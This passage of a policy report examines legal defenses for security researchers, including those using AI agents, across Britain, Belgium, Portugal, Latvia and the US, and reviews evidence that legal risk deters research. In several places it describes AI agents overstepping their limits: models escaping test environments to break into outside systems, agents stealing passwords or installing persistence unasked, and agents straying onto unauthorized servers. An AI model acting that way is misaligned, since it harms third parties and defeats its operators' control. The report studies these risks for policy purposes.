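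The government instead wants to put the defense in a National Security Bill, which it promised in May 2026 in the King's Speech, the annual statement of its plans. The UK Government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026) present the bill mainly as a response to the 2024 attack on children in Southport, so hacking law will compete for attention with much more emotive subjects. According to *Policy Pulse*, ministers told the Lords in July that the defense belonged in this bill, which they had still not published. British researchers apparently still had no statutory defense in early December.

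### How narrow the British defense may be

Soon after the King's Speech, people briefed by officials told the news site The Record that the planned defense would cover only scanning of internet-connected systems, and that researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a flaw (*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*). Researchers therefore could not check whether the flaw was real or how serious it was, although owners often want proof before they act on a report. Commercial services such as Shodan and Censys already scan the whole internet from outside Britain, so the defense would permit little that isn't already happening.

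The defense would also be available only to British nationals with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council, which grants chartered status in the profession. Officials reportedly said that about 300 people have the accreditation, or about 0.4% of the sector's nearly 70,000 workers. Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the government, said that tying the defense to qualifications would "criminalise the individual, not the act".

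These details come from unnamed sources, and the Home Office said it was still refining the proposal. *Policy Pulse* gave much the same account in June, based on an analysis presented at the CyberUK conference. The two accounts may share a source, so the second adds only limited support.

The government reportedly fears that a broader defense would give criminals legal cover. Industry groups reply that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive laws and have not reported trouble prosecuting hackers. The United States and Germany are weaker examples, because the United States relies on prosecutors' restraint and Germany convicted the Modern Solution programmer. Belgium is a better one, because its law lets anyone qualify but requires them to report within a day, which a criminal would find much harder to fake than a professional title.

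The British plan has one practical advantage over Belgium's approach, because a judge can easily tell whether someone has the required accreditation, while rulings on proportionality are much harder to predict. But that certainty would help only a few hundred people, many of whom probably work for firms that already test with their clients' permission.

### Whether the defenses would cover an AI agent

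None of these texts is known to mention AI agents. The British plan comes closest to excluding them, because the accredited person would have to carry out the test personally, not direct others to do it. The Record's sources pointed out that nobody had addressed whether an agent's work would count. A strict reading would also exclude senior testers who supervise junior staff, an arrangement many testing firms use.

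Belgium's conditions apply to the researcher's conduct and don't restrict tools, so a test run by an AI agent should qualify if the same test run by a person would. The deadlines are harder to meet with an agent, which might flag forty possible flaws at ten companies overnight. The 24-hour reporting period starts when a possible flaw is discovered, but it isn't clear whether that means when the agent flags it or when a person reads the results. The safe course is to assume the earlier time and have the agent stop once it has as many findings as its user can report within a day.

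Portugal's list of forbidden techniques creates a more serious problem, because users could lose the defense if their agent steals a password or installs a program to keep its access, even if they never asked it to. Researchers who use hosted models might also be unable to delete every copy of the data within ten days of the repair, as the rule requires, if the AI company keeps records that the agent took from the tested system.

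Latvia's explanatory note would be the hardest to satisfy with an AI agent. It requires a researcher to be certain that each action is safe, but people use agents so that they don't have to choose each action in advance. A researcher could approve every request before the agent sent it, but would lose most of the time saved. The German draft was less strict because the relevant intentions were those of the person in charge. It still required each step to be necessary, and an agent that tried ten exploits when one had already worked would have failed that condition.

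An agent can also access a server in another country without its user noticing. Belgium's exemption doesn't bind German prosecutors, so if a Belgian company keeps its data on a server in Frankfurt, the researcher may need protection in both countries. Restricting the agent to IP addresses in one country would reduce this risk but not remove it, because an IP address doesn't reliably show where a server is.

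### Whether people who only handle exploit code need a defense

These defenses excuse access to other people's computers, so the analyst in job A mostly doesn't need them. Neither does a researcher who has a model write an exploit and runs it only on their own copy of the software. Laws on attack tools rarely apply to either of them unless they have criminal intent.

In Britain, an analyst who traces malware back to the attacker's server still commits a crime by logging in, even to find out who else the attacker is targeting. A researcher who had done this during an investigation told The Record that a senior police officer had advised them not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Other researchers objected that a company can't buy insurance or instruct its staff based on such a remark. The planned defense would cover only scanning, not logging in to an attacker's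 server.

Belgium's exemption would not suit an analyst who collects threat intelligence from a server, because the analyst isn't looking for flaws to fix. The analyst would also have to notify the organization responsible for the server within 24 hours, and that organization could be the attacker. Governments that want to protect this work would need a separate rule with different reporting duties, perhaps to the police instead of the server's operator.

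### Britain's provision for testing AI models

Britain has moved faster on a defense for people who test AI models for a very different danger, the production of indecent images of children. Making or possessing such an image is a crime there, and AI-generated images can count. A developer who tested whether a model would produce one therefore risked committing the offense if it did.

In November 2025, the government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill to remove that risk. Ministers would designate AI developers and child protection groups, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, as authorized testers. They could check whether a model's safeguards stop it from producing child abuse images, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images. The government also planned to have experts help design measures to keep the images from leaking and to look after the testers.

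The bill became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* in the week before May 13, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). If the final text kept the government's proposed amendment unchanged, testers still need a designation before they can rely on it. An independent researcher who tests a model first and applies for designation later would have no protection.

Like the reported plan for the Computer Misuse Act, this design would protect only a short list of approved people. That restriction makes more sense for abuse images than for security research, because each image is harmful in itself, few organizations need to create them, and the government has good reason to control where they are stored. Software flaws are spread across millions of products, and a hobbyist who knows one obscure device may find a flaw that no accredited expert would.

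The provision would do something that HackerOne's AI safe harbor cannot, which is to protect testers from prosecution for what a model produces.

The exemption for testers of abuse images would be a poor template for testing whether models can write exploits. Those testers need an exemption because creating the image is a crime, whatever their purpose. The evaluator in job C, whose model attacks only the evaluator's own machines, normally commits no crime in Britain. A list of authorized exploit testers could make matters worse by leading people to think that everyone else needs permission for work that is already legal.

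## What the existing protections leave uncovered, and proposals to fill the gaps

A defense like Belgium's protects only against prosecution for entering someone else's computer. Defenders who use AI may also face lawsuits, restrictions in the AI provider's terms and refusals by the model, and their protection against each depends on the job. The example jobs compare as follows under American law.

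| Job | Risk | Main protection | Who could withdraw it | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: explaining malware | Prosecution | No hacking offense applies while the analyst enters nobody's system | Congress or a state legislature | Logging in to the attacker's server; illegal images in stolen files |
| A | Civil suit | The 2015 information-sharing act, for threat indicators | Congress, by letting it expire on December 11, 2026 | Breach of a confidentiality agreement; disclosure of other people's data |
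| A | Provider's terms | Vetted access that includes malware analysis | The provider | Mistaken account closures, with no independent appeal |
| A | Refusal | The same vetted access | The provider | Requests that the filters still block |
| B: attacking a client's system | Prosecution | The client's permission, and the Justice Department's policy if the test goes further | The client, for future tests; the department, at any time | State charges over machines the client doesn't control |
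| B | Civil suit | The client's contract | The client, for future tests | A suit by anyone else the agent affects |
| B | Provider's terms | Approval for offensive work and, at Anthropic, for serving clients | The provider | Losing the account in the middle of a job |
| B | Refusal | The same approval | The provider | Individuals who need an exploit, because only organizations qualify |
| C: measuring a model's attack skill | Prosecution | Ownership of the target machines and, if the model escapes, the rule that access must be intentional | Congress | An evaluator who lets the model continue after a warning |
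| C | Civil suit | None against the victims of an escape | Nobody | Negligence claims |
| C | Provider's terms | An AI research safe harbor, if the developer has adopted one | The developer, for future tests | Bans by developers that have made no such promise |
| C | Refusal | An agreement with the developer to supply a model with reduced safeguards | The developer | Evaluators without an agreement, who must use open-weight models |

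Existing protections cover prosecution better than the other three risks. In jobs A and C, a careful person usually commits no hacking offense, so it matters little that the Justice Department could cancel its policy.

### Where the gaps matter most

The tester in job B has almost no protection against a lawsuit from an outsider, such as a cloud supplier whose server the agent entered by mistake. A CFAA claim would probably fail because the access was not intentional, but the supplier could still sue under state law. A small firm may settle even a weak claim because it can't afford to fight.

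Publishing an exploit adds other grounds for a lawsuit. *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) treats publishing code that others may misuse as a separate risk. According to *Policy Pulse*, a federal judge ruled on trade-secret grounds in July 2026 that published research on an iPhone exploit must be deleted. Neither the Justice Department's policy nor the copyright exemption covers trade secrets. A company's promise not to sue might cover them, but only if that company owns the secret.

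Refusals by AI models probably affect far more people than lawsuits do, and no law limits these refusals. An analyst in job A can usually reduce them by passing an identity check, but that doesn't help an independent researcher who needs a working exploit, because only organizations get that access. Open-weight models eventually catch up, so the restriction hurts these researchers most just after a more capable model appears.

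In job C, an evaluator whose model escapes has probably committed no crime but has no protection from a negligence suit. That exposure is reasonable. If anyone has too little protection, it is the victim, who often can't recover purely financial losses.

### Evidence that legal risk deters research

The fullest evidence comes from Park and Thomas (2026), *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, the first interview study of how legal risk affects researchers' work and lives. They interviewed 36 researchers who had faced legal risk in the United States or Britain. These researchers described 130 projects and incidents from more than three decades. Park and Thomas also interviewed eight professionals, including lawyers, who together had supported thousands of researchers. According to disclose.io's summary, *Above the Parapets*, the interviews took 54 hours in total and ran from November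 2024 to January 2026.

Some of the researchers had abandoned projects, withdrawn talks or avoided whole areas of study. Others had found flaws and told nobody, for fear of what the owner would do. Park and Thomas call this stockpiling. Three people had received offers of "life-changing money" for their stockpiles and silence, sometimes from parties they couldn't identify. Stockpiling is the most troubling result, because an unreported flaw stays unfixed and the person holding it becomes a target.

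*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) reports that participants named contract law far more often than any other legal risk, because ordinary research often breaks a system's terms of service. The CFAA came second, followed by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (which contains section 1201), defamation, Britain's Computer Misuse Act and fraud, which can come up when researchers give false details to open test accounts. Neither the charging policy nor the copyright exemption covers contract claims, and only a company that suspends its own terms can remove that risk.

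Participants said that legal threats were disruptive and expensive even when the legal basis was doubtful and nobody acted on them. A few participants suffered much worse, including one who spent many months in custody and more than one whose conviction was later overturned. Because the study keeps everyone anonymous, readers can't judge whether those people would have met the Justice Department's definition of good faith. Lawyers made a large difference. One lawyer said that appearing on a client's behalf was sometimes enough to make a company back down. Researchers who hired their own lawyers were mostly pleased with them, while experiences with universities' lawyers were more often bad than good. Many participants doubted that recent improvements would last, since so many of them rest on informal decisions or nonbinding guidance.

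The study is good evidence that legal risk stops some valuable work, but it can't show how much, or how common these problems are. *Research on legal risk experiences*, Park's open call for participants on disclose.io's forum, invited good experiences as well as bad ones, but people with bad experiences have more reason to answer. Pisaniello and colleagues acknowledge that the interviews don't support quantitative comparisons and that their account of trends rests largely on participants' impressions.

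*Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) gives rough numbers from an online survey of 90 security researchers and 22 journalists. About half had received a legal threat. Of those, 73% consulted a lawyer and 63% changed nothing in their work. Only 8% of those threatened reported a lawsuit, and 8% a federal investigation (five or six people in each case). Among all respondents, 44% said that fear of threats had affected their work, although that includes threats from criminals. When people did withdraw something, their employer sometimes made the decision. Doe and Whittaker warn that their volunteers are not a random sample.

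Earlier evidence is more limited but supports the same conclusion. In 2018 the Center for Democracy & Technology published interviews with twenty researchers. Some were unsure how much legal weight a website's terms carried, according to Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities*. Gizmodo Australia reported that nearly half called the Digital Millennium Copyright Act a significant risk and that few felt able to work out what it allowed. New America's *Cybersecurity Research Should Not Be A Crime* reports that its Open Technology Institute took apart mobile apps and watched the data they sent, but fear of the same two laws limited which products it tested and which findings it published.

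Some of that worry should have faded since then, because the copyright exemption widened in 2018 and 2021. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025) describes the older risks as "considerably improved" in some respects.

Disclose.io and the website attrition.org also keep records of threats that became public. Attrition.org's *Legal Threats* includes Gianni Gnesa, who privately reported flaws in surveillance cameras but withdrew a 2015 conference talk about them after a manufacturer threatened him. It also includes Henrik Høyer, who faced charges after he found flaws in the computer systems of his son's kindergarten. These lists show that people who report flaws are sometimes threatened, but they can't be used to measure the risk because nobody knows how many threats stayed private or how many reports drew no threat.

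Prosecutions of good-faith researchers are much rarer than legal threats. The best-known American cases, against Auernheimer and Swartz, are both more than a decade old, and it isn't clear that either man would have met the 2022 definition of good-faith research. Some researchers probably overestimate the danger, but a threatening letter is enough to end a project if the employer doesn't want to pay a lawyer. Prosecutions may also be rare partly because cautious people avoid work that could lead to one.

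None of these studies reports separate results for AI-assisted work. *Above the Parapets* links the findings to how quickly Anthropic's Claude Mythos finds flaws, but Park and Thomas finished interviewing three months before Anthropic gave outside organizations access to that model. The measurements of refusals show that models turn away legitimate defenders, which is a different problem from fear of the law. It is unknown whether using an agent makes people more likely to abandon a test or receive a threat.

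### Adding a research defense to the CFAA

The security company Rapid7 (2021) proposed amending the CFAA to give researchers a defense against civil suits if they acted "solely for the purpose of good faith security research". The defense would cover suits based on the usual $5,000 in losses, so a victim could presumably still sue over a physical injury or a threat to public health.

The amendment would change the civil-suit entry for job B, but by less than it seems. If an agent strays onto a supplier's server before the tester notices, the tester already has an answer to a lawsuit, because the access was not intentional. The new defense would matter more to a tester who noticed and carried on for a few minutes to find out what had happened, or to a bounty hunter who misjudged a program's scope. Either would have to prove good faith, and the supplier could still bring claims under state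 law. The draft also doesn't cover criminal prosecution, so a researcher could defeat the lawsuit and still depend on the Justice Department choosing not to prosecute.

Extending the defense to criminal cases would change the prosecution entry for job B. Courts would have to apply the defense, and a new administration could not cancel it. Congress could adopt reporting deadlines like Belgium's to exclude people who never meant to report anything. But the defense would do almost nothing for jobs A and C, because the analyst enters no computer and the evaluator can't easily claim to be working solely on the target's security.

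People who test chatbots would gain more from a change to the rule in *Power Ventures*. EFF's *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025) calls that decision "misguided" because it lets the owner of a site that is not fully public invoke the act by sending a user a personal notice. Most AI accounts sit behind a login, so a provider that bans a researcher can send such a notice and turn a dispute over terms into a possible crime. If Congress made bypassing a technical barrier a condition of unauthorized access, an evaluator who opened a second account would risk another ban and perhaps a contract claim, but not prison. Giving a false name could still lead to a fraud accusation.

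### Rules for AI providers

Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack requires a lack of permission, and disclose.io wants other states to copy it. This could affect the refusal entries for jobs A and B, but probably not by much, because developers could still refuse to help with authorized tests. The definition is still worth adopting because it takes little effort and removes one excuse for refusing.

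*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* notes that a New Jersey bill defines catastrophic harm without mentioning cyberattacks. Michigan's bill excludes "evaluating the foundation model" from its definition of deploying it. That helps a company that evaluates its own model, but not a tester who uses the model against a client's server.

A stronger rule, which no state has, would forbid providers to treat an authorized test as misuse. It would change the entry for job B on provider terms, since a provider could not close an account over work that the target's owner had approved. The analyst in job A would also benefit if the rule covered malware from the employer's own network. The effect on refusals is less certain, because a model can decline a request without anyone accusing the user of misuse. To prevent refusals, legislators would have to require an answer, and a company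 might object that the government can't make it write exploits.

The provider also has to know which tests are authorized. The group that used Claude Code for espionage in 2025 claimed to be testing defenses, and anyone can forge a contract. Workable protection would probably cover vetted users who register the client, the permitted machines and the dates before a test begins. If the agent accessed any other machine, the provider could suspend the account immediately, but it would have to give reasons and let an independent reviewer check the decision. Longpre and colleagues proposed something similar for people who test models.

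This would burden small firms with paperwork and give the provider a list of its customers' clients, which some clients would refuse to allow. But it is the only proposal for job B that limits what a provider can do to an honest tester's account.

### Making careless evaluators responsible

The EFF has focused on the people harmed by AI tests. In *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (November 2026), McKinney and Python wrote that some of the world's largest technology companies had neglected basic precautions while testing models on internet-connected systems, and had monitored the tests so poorly that they discovered most of the break-ins long afterward.

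Legal duties based on that diagnosis would change the civil-suit entry for job C in the victim's favor. A company in Hugging Face's position could point to a specific failure to isolate or monitor a test, instead of arguing from scratch about what a reasonable evaluator does. But the clearer standard would often be useless to victims unless Congress also let them recover purely financial losses. In October, a House Democrat circulated a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

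Such duties could reach further than their supporters intend. Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues, also writing for the EFF, discuss tests and tasks that are highly likely to cause harm and are run by any "AI developer or deployer." A two-person firm that sends an agent into a client's network could count as a deployer, and precautions designed for OpenAI might put the firm out of business. Tying the duty to the likely harm, as their wording suggests, would help, because an agent that can contact only twelve listed addresses needs much less supervision than one with open internet access.

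### Help that needs no new law

Companies could act without waiting for Congress. *Above the Parapets* reports that Park and Thomas ask them to consider pledging not to threaten good-faith researchers, and ask law enforcement agencies to put non-pursuit policies in writing. Money for lawyers may be just as useful. If one letter from a lawyer can end a baseless threat, a grant may help an independent researcher as much as a statutory defense that takes a year of litigation to prove. The Security Research Legal Defense Fund, which disclose.io lists as a partner in *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards & Tools*, helps pay for researchers' representation.

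### The case against new protection

Opponents of new protections can correctly argue that a client's permission covers a tester whether they run an agent or type every command, since the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's assistant as a tool in *Amazon*. A defense limited to AI-assisted work would also be strange, because it would excuse someone who used an agent but not someone who ran the same exploit by hand. That is a good reason to write any defense without mentioning AI. Existing rules still leave testers exposed to refusals and closed accounts, because the tool belongs to another company.

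Good faith is also easy to claim. Rapid7 acknowledged, while arguing for its own amendment, that criminals would profess good intentions to confound prosecutors and plaintiffs. A legal defense can address this by requiring the defendant to prove good faith and by relying on conduct that leaves a record, such as a prompt report to the owner. Logs of an agent's instructions would also make a false story harder to maintain, and most vetted users have already agreed to let the provider keep such logs.

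A more serious objection is that victims would lose remedies, particularly under a draft like Rapid7's, which removes some civil claims and leaves the crime in place. Suppose a supplier spends $20,000 investigating a tester's agent that entered its server. If the tester acted in good faith, the supplier would lose its federal claim for that money, although it did nothing wrong and never agreed to the test. It would be fairer to do the opposite, giving careful researchers a criminal defense and letting the supplier recover its reasonable costs, because a testing firm can insure itself against those costs but not against a prison sentence.

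Few people would want a research defense to protect careless evaluators. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed the escapes of 2026 on avoidable mistakes by the people who built the test environments. Rapid7 said that protection should not extend to researchers who act recklessly. Requiring that a test be "designed to avoid any harm" may not exclude careless evaluators, because an evaluator can sincerely believe that an environment is closed without checking. A statute could expressly make that check a condition of the defense.

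In a different setting, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) opposes limits on liability for major technology firms. *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, by EPIC director Alan Butler, opposes a Senate telecommunications bill that would restrict lawsuits and state enforcement against these firms. Butler argues that it is dangerous to relieve them of responsibility now, because AI is exposing flaws in communications networks at an alarming rate.

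Companies say they won't share information about flaws without legal protection, because a customer, a shareholder or a state attorney general could use the admission against them, according to *Is AI Moving Too Quickly for Cybersecurity*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The companies' cooperation has become more important since July, when the White House set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for AI vulnerabilities run from the Treasury Department.

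That dispute is about companies with insecure products, not the researchers who find the flaws. A legal defense for researchers would not excuse a manufacturer, and it might give customers more evidence to sue with. EPIC's argument does apply to a large AI company that wants a research defense to cover the damage done by its own escaped models. To address companies' fear of sharing, Congress could protect reporting a flaw and still let customers sue over the harm the flaw caused.
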